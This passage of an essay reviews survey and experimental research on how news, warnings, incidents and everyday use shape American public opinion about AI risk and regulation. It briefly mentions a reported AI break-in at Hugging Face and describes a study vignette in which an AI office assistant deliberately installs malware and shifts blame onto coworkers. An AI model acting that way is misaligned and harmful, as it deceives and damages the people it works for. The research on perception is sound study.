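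For vivid incidents, the opposite question matters more, which is whether stories about present harms make people more worried about catastrophe. If availability works as narrowly as Tversky and Kahneman's flood-plain example suggests, they should not have this effect. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this with the people who saw headlines about present harms, but their article concentrates on the distraction argument. Their data are public, so another researcher could check without running a new experiment.

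### How far a single text moves people

A longer, one-sided text can have a much larger effect than a few headlines. In May 2024, researchers gave American adults a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a one-sentence definition. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the favorable article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the unfavorable one predicted that students might stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

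The unfavorable article lowered support for further development of AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80. The favorable article, which was of similar length, raised them by 0.24 and 0.40 points, so the unfavorable article's effects were two to three times as large. The unfavorable article also made people trust science less and agree more that scientists should understand the problems before releasing new AI applications.

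Jones's daily survey includes almost the same question about further AI development, on a scale of the same length, and the average answer fell by 0.53 points in two years. Reading a single article shifted answers by more than that in a few minutes. Answers to Jones's question have a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.6 points, so the article's effect was probably around 0.4 SD.

Part of the explanation is that participants read only one side of the argument and were questioned immediately afterward. Another part may be a design flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that did not apply to the control group. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, about a third of the people who received an article are missing from the final sample, and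 those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because both groups faced the same rule. Support for development differed by 0.91 points between them.

Support for federal regulation changed much less. It rose by 0.21 points after the unfavorable article and did not clearly fall after the favorable one. Most readers probably favored regulation already, as most respondents did in the polls on chatbot deaths, so few were left to persuade.

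*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence that a frightening text can change views in one sitting. The study recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and questioned them before and after they read a packet of articles. The analysis covers the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about the large language models behind chatbots or about the systems that recommend products and videos. A separate group of 97 read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risk and other severe harms.

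The Doomsday readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, so it can be very large even when the change is modest.

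The result on society is more trustworthy than the one on safety testing. The researchers asked the question about society in the same words before and after the reading, but they used two different sets of questions about safety testing, and every participant got the sets in the same order. If the second set invited more doubtful answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The same problem affects the most relevant outcome, agreement that humans may lose control of AI, on which the evidence was inconclusive. It would be odd if a packet about catastrophe had no effect on that belief, but a study of 97 people who answered different questions before and after can't rule that out.

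The main experiment tested the effect of wording. Half of the neutral packets described AI in human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half used impersonal phrases instead, such as "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues analyzed the two technologies together, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Critics of AI journalism have worried that human terms make a program seem like a creature with plans of its own. If they do, the effect of one reading is small, though years of exposure could have an effect that a single session would miss.

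### The Harvard audience

A survey at Harvard University suggests that people who know little about a subject are the easiest to persuade, as one might expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of an event on March 11, 2026, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward.

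About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because people chose among seven ranges and it moved up by one. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

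| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The organizers asked about earlier exposure only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have concluded that they had known very little, while those who were unmoved might have felt that they already knew the material. That would produce the same pattern even if earlier exposure made no difference. There was also no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them.

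The audience was also unusually worried about AI. Before anyone spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their typical estimate of the danger was ten times the 5 percent median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey shows that an hour of discussion can move some people who are already receptive, but not how a random group of Americans would have responded to the same event.

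### Whether vividness adds to a warning

None of the warnings so far is about one particular person, so they test whether alarming information changes minds, not whether vividness makes it more persuasive. In an early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a nationally representative American sample read a sentence that linked AI either to social progress or to "Pandora's box", with or without images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence and 55 percent after the ominous one. The images made no difference. That fits poorly with the idea that films prepared Engagious's participants to be horrified, although the break-in was a real event and the menacing AIs in the images were fictional.

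Campaigners surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find messages about AI that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). They wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about catastrophic risk came last.

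The result is weaker evidence against warnings about catastrophe than it seems. A forced choice shows which message people prefer, and one message has to rank last, but it doesn't measure how much any message changes the reader's mind. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, where participants didn't have to choose between headlines about catastrophe and headlines about jobs, the headlines about catastrophe did raise concern.

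The test also found that a personal story doesn't always work better. One message was a short anecdote in which AI had been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, whose other two messages scored about average. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the subject matters more than how it is told, and that stories work poorly when listeners can't connect them to their own lives.

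They think that the death of Adam Raine did make that connection, because any parent can imagine losing a child. Participants in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Raine and Sewell Setzer. Online searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero through three years of warnings about extinction, but rose after news of Raine's death in late August 2025. Searching takes effort, so this is better evidence of salience than an answer to a pollster. But a few curious people can cause a visible rise in a rare search, and search trends don't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

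Two much more careful experiments examine the idea that a risk persuades people once it feels personal, though neither is about the risks of AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an AI writing tool to help people imagine how a distant policy problem would affect their own lives. Each participant first fills in a form about their circumstances. The system uses the answers to write the opening of a story about an event in that person's life, predict the event's consequences and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story, and can accept or ignore short continuations that the system offers.

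The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 participants. One group used the system for about six minutes to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants that train doctors. In the second experiment, which had 894 participants, the equivalent group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. In both experiments, one comparison group read an ordinary expert-written story related to the topic, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the risk felt to participants' own lives and what they wanted done about it. The table gives the personalized story's advantage in standard deviations (SD).

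| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the risk | Ordinary story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the risk | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Ordinary story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to the risk by nearly the same amount for satellites and science funding, even among participants who disliked AI. Attitudes changed moderately on satellites and hardly at all on science funding. A risk can therefore come to feel personal without changing what someone wants the government to do.

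Subtracting the table's row for the ordinary story from its row for unrelated writing gives a rough estimate of the ordinary story's effect. The story made the risk feel closer by about 0.44 SD on science funding and 0.52 SD on satellites, but its effects on policy attitudes were about −0.06 and +0.13 SD, both close to zero. A newspaper report on a chatbot death is also an ordinary story about other people. If the same pattern applies to AI, such a report would make the danger feel nearer to many readers but leave most of their views on regulation unchanged.

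Familiarity is one explanation for the difference between the topics. On science funding, people who said they knew little about the subject moved by 0.32 SD compared with readers of the ordinary story, while better-informed people barely moved. Newcomers moved most at Harvard too. Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed their measure between the experiments, from two questions about attitudes to seven sliders that left more room for answers to rise, so some of the gap between 0.16 and 0.54 may come from better measurement.

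AI regulation looks more like science funding, because most people have heard of AI and most already favor rules. Losing control of an AI system is probably more like the satellites, because the danger is unfamiliar and few people have a settled view of it. If so, a vivid story about the break-in at Hugging Face should change more minds than another story about a chatbot and a teenager, even though the chatbot story is much sadder. Testing that guess would require repeating the experiment with AI incidents as the topic.

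### Blame that spreads from one system to others

An incident involves one company's product, so its effect on general concern about AI depends on whether people generalize from that product to other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) ran two experiments on whether people who read about one AI behaving badly think worse of other AIs. In the first, 720 Americans read a story about an unnamed office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant followed standard procedure. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and got its coworkers into trouble. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely that assistant and assistants of its kind in general were to act immorally.

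In the second experiment, with 684 Americans, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and described it as either human or artificial. This time they asked about all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. The table shows average ratings after the innocent and harmful versions.

| Culprit in the story | Rating of the culprit | Group rated | Rating of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 → 3.93 |
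| Human assistant | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants | 2.67 → 3.49 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general | 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general | 4.05 → 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one chatbot's bad behavior damaged the reputation of chatbots, and one human assistant's bad behavior damaged that of human assistants. The chatbots' rating worsened more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment found a double standard. An AI named Ezal made people think worse of AIs in general by 1.10 points, or about 0.8 SD, a large effect. About 40 percent of the damage to Ezal's own rating carried over to all AIs, but when Ezal was described as human, only 3 percent carried over to all humans.

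Participants, however, started with a worse opinion of humans in general (4.05) than of AIs in general (2.51), so they learned nothing new about humanity from one more dishonest employee. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, they thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. The double standard is therefore in how quickly people's opinions change, not in how severely they judge each group overall.

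*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports a similar effect in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. After reading that an algorithm had made a mistake, people thought worse of other algorithms, and they generalized less from a mistake by a human official. These experiments used errors, while Manoli and colleagues used deliberate wrongdoing, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on believing that a machine meant harm.

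Both teams attribute this to how people think about groups. We know many humans and how much they differ, so we attribute one person's misconduct to that person. People tend to see members of other groups as alike, and they may see all AIs as one such group. They also have less experience of AI to weigh against a bad example, and they expect software to be competent and obedient, so a failure is more surprising. Manoli and colleagues offer these explanations tentatively because they did not test them directly.

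Apart from these two explanations, there is a sensible reason for blame to spread. Millions of people use copies of the same AI model, whereas human assistants have separate minds. If one copy gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice, the others could do the same. This justifies distrust of every product built on that model, less distrust of a rival company's model, and very little distrust of software that reads medical scans.

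In one study summarized in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, they became less willing to use the others, including unrelated ones. The researchers called this a "one bad apple" effect.

If spillover comes from people treating all AIs as alike, it should shrink as they learn to tell them apart. Some consumers already do, such as those who downloaded Claude to support Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Normalization could weaken the effect of incidents even if it doesn't make people less afraid, because users who know several chatbots may respond to a scandal involving one by switching to another.

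The assistant's sabotage happens to resemble the break-in at Hugging Face, so these experiments are a useful guide to how people might react. But they measured beliefs about the character of AIs, not support for regulation or fear of catastrophe. A reader could decide that AIs in general are less trustworthy and still want no response beyond better passwords.

### How long the effects last

In the experiments on warnings, people answered questions within minutes of reading or, at Harvard, the same evening. General research on persuasion gives a reason to expect most of the effect to disappear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which AI systems and skilled human persuaders tried to change people's views on topics other than harm from AI through written conversations. Immediately afterward, the AI had moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points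 and the humans by 7.3. At a later follow-up, the AI's effect was 1.9 points and the humans' was no longer detectable.

The AI's effect faded to about 15 percent of its original size. If the mock news article on the risks of AI faded at the same rate, its 0.67-point effect on support for development would shrink to about 0.1 points. Jones would need 2,000 respondents a week to detect a shift of roughly that size, and this estimate assumes that everyone in the country had read the article. If only a fifth of the public had read it, the national change would be 0.02 points, which no existing poll could detect.

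Conversations and news articles may fade at different rates, so this is only an illustration. It does show why a large effect in an experiment is compatible with flat polls, and how large an experiment would have to be to settle the matter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly

16 / *d*² people in each group

Researchers would need 100 people in each group to detect an immediate effect of 0.4 SD. If 15 percent of that effect remained, *d* would be 0.06, and they would need about 4,400 people in each group at the follow-up, plus enough extra at the start to make up for those who don't return. The largest experiment on warnings, Hoes and Gilardi's third, had about 1,200 in each group.

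Duration is one gap in these experiments. Another is that none isolated the effect of a real incident by giving a random half of participants the facts about Raine, Minab or Hugging Face. Hoes and Gilardi came closest by adapting real headlines, but their participants read five at once, so the results don't show the effect of any single headline. In an experiment on Raine, many people in the control group would already know the story, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect on people hearing it for the first time. An experiment on an invented assistant avoids this problem. The Hugging Face break-in would be easier to study than Raine, at least while few people know about it.

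Random assignment also removes much of what makes an incident powerful in ordinary life. A paid Prolific participant who reads a story alone doesn't hear it again from other sources or discuss it with friends and co-workers. An experiment could therefore underestimate the effect of a major scandal, even though it overestimates the effect of an ordinary article by making people read to the end.

The outcomes are also limited, because nearly all of these studies asked for ratings on a scale, which commit respondents to nothing. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition on responsible AI among the 19 outcomes in their first two experiments, though their article focuses on ratings of risk. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act but did not observe whether anyone did. Neither team asked how people would vote, and a text that shifts a rating of AI by half a point might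 not change how anyone votes.

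## Surveys of workers, students and parents as AI becomes routine

People occasionally read about harm from AI, but a growing number use an AI tool every working day. If institutional endorsement makes people less worried about AI, the effect should appear among workers and students whose employers and schools have adopted it. Pollsters now survey both groups regularly.

### How far employers and schools have gone

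Gallup asks American employees about AI every quarter. In the table, the February 2026 results come from *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026), the second-quarter results from *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), and the August results from Gallup's tracking page.

| Share of U.S. employees (%) | February | Second quarter | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work daily | 13 | 15 | 16 |
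| Use it a few times a week or more | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Use it at least a few times a year | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| Say their employer has integrated AI | 41 | 47 | 49 |

Employers have adopted AI faster than they have explained it to their employees. Only 26 percent of employees in August said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI, and in the second quarter one in five didn't know whether their employer had adopted it. An employer's endorsement can't reassure employees who are unaware of it. In technology companies 44 percent of employees use AI daily, compared with between 8 and 17 percent in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

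The figures on how many employers require AI are much less reliable. HRTechEdge's *Survey Finds Most Companies Now Require Employees to Use AI* reports that 58 percent of 1,295 business leaders said their company required AI, 24 percent for every role and 34 percent for some. The survey came from a company that sells an AI résumé tool. Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, surveyed workers instead. Of these, 22 percent said they had official tools they were expected to use, and 42 percent said their tools were approved but optional. The 22 percent figure is easier to believe, because only about half of employees say their employer has adopted AI, and an employer is unlikely to require AI before adopting it.

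Schools have moved faster than employers. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, found that the share of K-12 students whose school has AI rules rose from 51 to 74 percent in a year. Among students at schools with rules, the share who may use AI for schoolwork rose from 55 to 65 percent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all students whose school has rules that permit AI:

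2025: 0.51 × 0.55 ≈ 28%
2026: 0.74 × 0.65 ≈ 48%

Permission is the mildest form of endorsement, though, and only 28 percent of students said their school provides AI tools for their work. Some universities have gone further. In 2025 California State University bought ChatGPT access for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That July the American Federation of Teachers announced a training academy, with $23 million in funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A teachers' union's endorsement is persuasive because people expect a union to be suspicious of technology that could replace its members, but parents might find it less persuasive if they learned that AI companies were funding the academy.

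Pew found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that 24 percent use them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

### The normalization hypothesis

The strongest version of the hypothesis is that people come to accept AI in the following way, without anyone having to argue for it. Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI system is safe, so when a school or hospital adopts one, they infer that somebody competent has checked it. They then use it hundreds of times without anything terrible happening, and that experience influences them more than a news story about a stranger. Before long they depend on it, and a rule that might slow it down or take it away feels like a personal loss. When the next chatbot death is in the news, they find it sad but keep using AI, just as they keep driving after hearing about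 a car crash.

If the hypothesis is right, surveys should show that regular AI users worry less than other people and want fewer rules. Some evidence supports the first prediction. In Gallup's survey of young people, 44 percent of daily users said AI makes them excited, compared with 4 percent of those who never use it. Sixty percent of non-users said it makes them anxious, compared with 28 percent of daily users, and 59 percent said it makes them angry, compared with 18 percent of daily users.

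Workers also tend to use AI more and be more enthusiastic about it when their managers support it. Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it frequently, and 7.4 times as likely to strongly agree that it gives them more chances to do what they do best. I suspect the second ratio is inflated because some people like their workplace and strongly agree with most favorable statements about it. That would produce a high ratio even if managers had no influence on anyone's view of AI.

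### The young use it most and expect the most harm

Comparing age groups can help show whether attitudes toward AI vary with use, because young adults use chatbots far more than older adults. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports what 5,119 adults said in February 2026 about AI's impact over the next 20 years.

| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Expect harm to society | Expect harm to themselves | Not sure about society |
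|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | 48 | 37 | 8 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | 39 | 30 | 12 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | 38 | 28 | 12 |
| 65+ | 12 | 23 | 35 | 28 | 21 |

Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely as those 65 and older to use chatbots. They are also the most likely to expect what Pew calls "a somewhat or very negative impact" on both society and themselves.

Part of the age gap in expected harm exists because older people are more often unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 52 percent of those under 30 expect harm to society, compared with 43 or 44 percent in each older group. People aged 30 to 49 and people over 65 are therefore about equally negative, even though 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49 use chatbots and only 23 percent of those over 65 do. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that using chatbots strongly reduces concern, unless something else about being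 in one's thirties or forties offsets the effect.

Growth in use doesn't line up with changes in worry either. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 17 points among people aged 50 to 64, and the share more concerned than excited fell by nine, as the hypothesis predicts. But use rose by even more, 20 points, among people aged 30 to 49, and their concern went up by four. Among adults under 30, use rose by 11 points and concern by 16. (Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot and in 2026 whether they use one, so the growth may be somewhat larger than these figures.)

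Young people surveyed by Gallup became more negative about AI over a year in which they used it no more than before. The share who said AI makes them excited fell from 36 to 22 percent, and the share who said it makes them angry rose from 22 to 31 percent. Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points and hopefulness by 11, but anger and anxiety did not clearly change. The share of daily users stayed about the same, so an influx of reluctant new users is unlikely to explain the shift.

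Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that Gen Z's anger about AI may come from shrinking prospects for entry-level workers, and noted that its oldest members are the angriest. Among employed Gen Zers, the share who think the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits rose from 37 to 48 percent in the same year. The 74 (2026), an education news site, cites a Gallup study in which 42 percent of bachelor's students had reconsidered their major because of AI.

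Endorsement by schools does seem to go with students' confidence in their own skill. In the previous year's survey, Gallup (2025) found that 57 percent of students whose schools allow AI felt prepared to use it after graduation, compared with 32 percent of students whose schools don't. In 2026 the share of K-12 students who expected to know how to use AI rose by 12 points, to 56 percent. Students can be good at using AI and still resent what it may do to the jobs they are studying for.

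### Regular users also want rules

The second prediction, that users want fewer rules, has less support than the first. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation of AI, against 66 percent of all respondents. Even among people who said they love AI, 57 percent wanted more. A Johns Hopkins University poll from June 2026 also found that daily users and people with a positive view of AI want regulation. The Rutgers poll found that New Jersey adults who had asked AI about mental health favored rules more than others did.

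Frequent users differ sharply from other people in how they feel about AI in general. The next table compares the two groups on that and on narrower questions. The first row is from Navigator, which grouped infrequent users with people who have never used AI. The other rows are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July, and compare people who used AI many times in the past month with people who did not use it at all.

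| Answer | Frequent users (%) | Infrequent or non-users (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | 26 | 58 | 32 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 29 | 54 | 25 |
| Negative for children's safety online | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 63 | 71 | 8 |
| Negative for jobs | 57 | 58 | 1 |
| Negative for privacy | 69 | 68 | −1 |

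Heavy users are within a point of being as pessimistic as non-users about AI's effects on jobs and privacy. They view AI more favorably overall because they see more benefits to weigh against these harms. In Annenberg's spring survey, 72 percent of heavy users and 31 percent of non-users expected AI to be good for medical research. In Zaller's terms, using AI appears to add favorable considerations to the average without removing the unfavorable ones. Demand for rules rests mostly on the unfavorable ones, so it can persist even when people are quite enthusiastic about AI.

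*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers, 2026) fits this reading. Half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and so did 48 percent of daily users. Navigator asked people to weigh anxiety against hope, so a daily user who feels both could still answer that they are more hopeful. Rutgers also found that at least 76 percent of Americans want employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, while fewer than 6 percent disagree. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, so even if every opponent of disclosure were a daily user, only about one daily user in four would oppose it.

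Gallup's young non-users don't fit as well, since they were far more anxious than young daily users on a question that didn't mention hope. One reason may be that young and old non-users avoid AI for different reasons. Only 19 percent of the young never use AI, and many of them have probably refused it on purpose, while many older non-users have never had a reason to try it.

Some evidence supports normalization. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of heavy users and 15 percent of non-users thought the government's current level of AI regulation was about right. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and party can't explain it, because Democrats and Republicans use AI equally often. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), respondents were asked whose judgment they would trust more on AI regulation, an AI company's chief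 executive or their member of Congress. Daily users preferred the executive by 44 to 34 percent, while all adults preferred their member of Congress by 34 to 26. Heavy use may therefore affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want any. But the question offered only two choices. When Navigator let people pick three bodies from a longer list, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose AI companies.

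### Why comparing users with non-users can mislead

All these comparisons are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people at one moment. Users and non-users differ in many other ways that may explain their opinions. Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026; not the sociologist with the daily survey) found that employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) describes an Ipsos survey in which use was concentrated among college graduates and people earning six figures. Such people have less to fear from almost any economic change. Navigator found that Americans who are confident about their own finances or the economy lean hopeful about AI by 44 to 29 percent, while the economically anxious lean anxious by 49 to 23. This divide is about two-thirds as wide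 as the one between frequent users and people who seldom or never use AI.

Causation can also run the other way, since people who already like AI are more likely to take it up. Kemp gives a similar warning about productivity. Among employees who use AI for one or two purposes, 45 percent say it makes them more productive, compared with 90 percent of those who use it for seven or more. But employees who see more value in AI may look for more ways to use it.

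Changes over time are even easier to misread, because people move between the groups. Consider an invented population of 100 people:

| Invented figures | Users' share | Concern among users | Concern among non-users | Overall concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30% | 40% | 60% | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54% |
| Year 2 | 60% | 45% | 65% | 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 65 = 53% |

Concern rose by five points among both users and non-users, but overall concern fell by one point because 30 people moved from the more worried group to the less worried one. That shift lowered the average by six points (0.3 × 20), while the rise within the groups added five. A pollster who reported only the overall figure would conclude that concern had barely changed.

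The same figures can arise when worry rises but the flat average hides it, or when almost nobody changes their mind. To illustrate the second case, suppose 30 of the 100 people used AI all along, 30 started between the two years, and 40 never used it.

| Invented group | If use calms people | If calmer people start using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI all along (30 people) | 40% → 45% | 40% → 40% |
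| Started using AI (30 people) | 60% → 45% | 50% → 50% |
| Never used AI (40 people) | 60% → 65% | 67.5% → 65% |

Both columns reproduce the earlier table exactly. In the first, bad news raises concern among everyone except the new users, whom using AI has made much less worried. In the second, new users were already less worried than other non-users, and only one person in the population changes their answer. Concern still rises among users because the new users are more worried than existing users, and among non-users because the less worried ones have left the group. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

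We can estimate how much rising worry the spread of AI could have hidden in Pew's flat figures. Chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. In the polls above, frequent users and non-users differ by 25 to 32 points in their general view of AI. If use caused that whole difference, its spread would have lowered national concern by four or five points:

0.16 × 25 = 4 points
0.16 × 32 ≈ 5 points

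The steady 51 percent could therefore mask up to about five points of growing worry, well short of the 14-point jump in 2023. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the difference comes from who takes up AI, and many new users use it only occasionally.

### Following the same people

A panel, which interviews the same people again, could distinguish the two columns of the invented example. The researcher would look at the people who started using AI and check whether their worry fell afterward or had been lower all along. The estimate is

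(change among new users) − (change among people who never used AI)

which is −15 − 5 = −20 points in the first column and 0 − (−2.5) = +2.5 in the second. Subtracting each person's earlier answer removes anything about them that stays the same, such as education or temperament. It doesn't remove things that change at the same time. Someone who gets a better job may start using AI and feel more cheerful about the future for reasons unrelated to AI. Only experiments that assign use at random deal with that.

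Annenberg has the right data because it interviewed most of its spring respondents again in the summer. Their answers about how often they use AI correlate at only 0.66 between the two surveys, so many had changed their habits. But Annenberg's published tables sort people into users and non-users afresh each time, which makes the misreading described above easy. Between the two surveys, the share expecting AI to harm the country rose from 46 to 54 percent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 percent among heavy users, which readers could take to mean that the two groups' views were moving apart.

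The makeup of the groups had also changed. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent. If the people who cut back were the disappointed ones, the non-user group gained people with negative views, and both averages would move as they did without anyone changing their opinion. Changes this size in groups of 200 to 500 people could also be chance. Because use fell, Annenberg's panel would be better for studying people who give up AI than people who start using it.

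Pew and Gallup could probably run the same analysis on their own panels, with more people and over a longer period. Gallup's would be especially useful because Gallup could identify employees whose employer adopted AI between surveys. A worker's opinion of AI has less influence on the employer's decision to adopt it than on the worker's own decision to use a chatbot.

### Where AI is required and where people choose it

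No survey described here compares people whose employer requires AI with similar people who chose it, though several offer indirect evidence. In Trade and Industry Development's *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs*, 29 percent of workers said they would feel negatively if they had to use AI every day. That question was hypothetical, and workers' behavior suggests more reluctance. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries in which 54 percent had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, though some may have done so only because the tool was bad at the task.

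In Gallup's February poll, many workers who don't use AI said they prefer to work without it, have ethical objections or worry about data privacy (Sanders, 2026). A training day wouldn't address these reasons. Fear of being monitored is a separate issue. In a poll for the AFL-CIO, the American federation of labor unions, 7 percent of workers said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, and 94 percent said workers should know. The federation is campaigning on the subject, which may have affected the poll's wording, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

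If Kasperson and colleagues are right about voluntariness, requiring people to use AI should raise worry. This would be difficult to test in offices because senior leaders are more likely to face such mandates. Omni Calculator found that 36 percent of them have tools they are expected to use, compared with 19 percent of ordinary staff. Senior leaders also have more influence over how their company uses AI and less reason to fear it, so simply comparing workers with and without mandates could make mandates look reassuring.

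Less is known about teachers. In a Pew survey of American public school teachers in late 2023, 25 percent thought AI tools do more harm than good in K-12 education, 6 percent thought they do more good than harm, and about a third weren't sure. The survey came before most of the growth in school AI rules and before the union's academy, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a description of teachers' views now.

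Navigator's October poll provides the most direct evidence on parents. Mothers were more anxious than hopeful by 46 to 21 percent, almost the same as women in general (45 to 21). Fathers were more hopeful than anxious, by 37 to 29, while men in general were evenly split. Having children therefore does little to explain worry about AI, at least on a general question, which is surprising because so much of the news about chatbots has concerned teenagers. Gallup found that children whose parents use AI often are much more likely to use it often themselves. Of the 59 percent of students who had talked with their parents about AI, 79 percent had discussed the danger of relying on it too much, and 61 percent had discussed school rules. Families are therefore also stations in Kasperson and colleagues' sense, and many seem to pass on warnings about AI along with the habit of using it.

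### Where the state promotes AI in schools

China is the obvious place to look for the effects of official endorsement. A 2017 national plan called for AI courses in primary and secondary schools, and the city of Beijing required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year from September 2025. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

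The timing makes it difficult to credit the schools. In 2022, before ChatGPT and three years before Beijing's requirement, 78 percent of Chinese respondents to an Ipsos survey already agreed. The state's longer campaign may have contributed, but so may government-controlled news media and decades of rapid growth in which new technology came with higher incomes. Ipsos also interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

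Estonia would make a cleaner test. In September 2025 its government and private companies began giving AI tools to tenth and eleventh graders and training their teachers. The program excluded twelfth graders in its first year. Surveys of all three grades before and after the rollout could show whether worry about AI fell more among the students who received the tools, without comparing students who chose to use AI with those who didn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because twelfth graders could use chatbots on their own and were closer to looking for a job.

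## Experiments in which people use AI or hear it recommended

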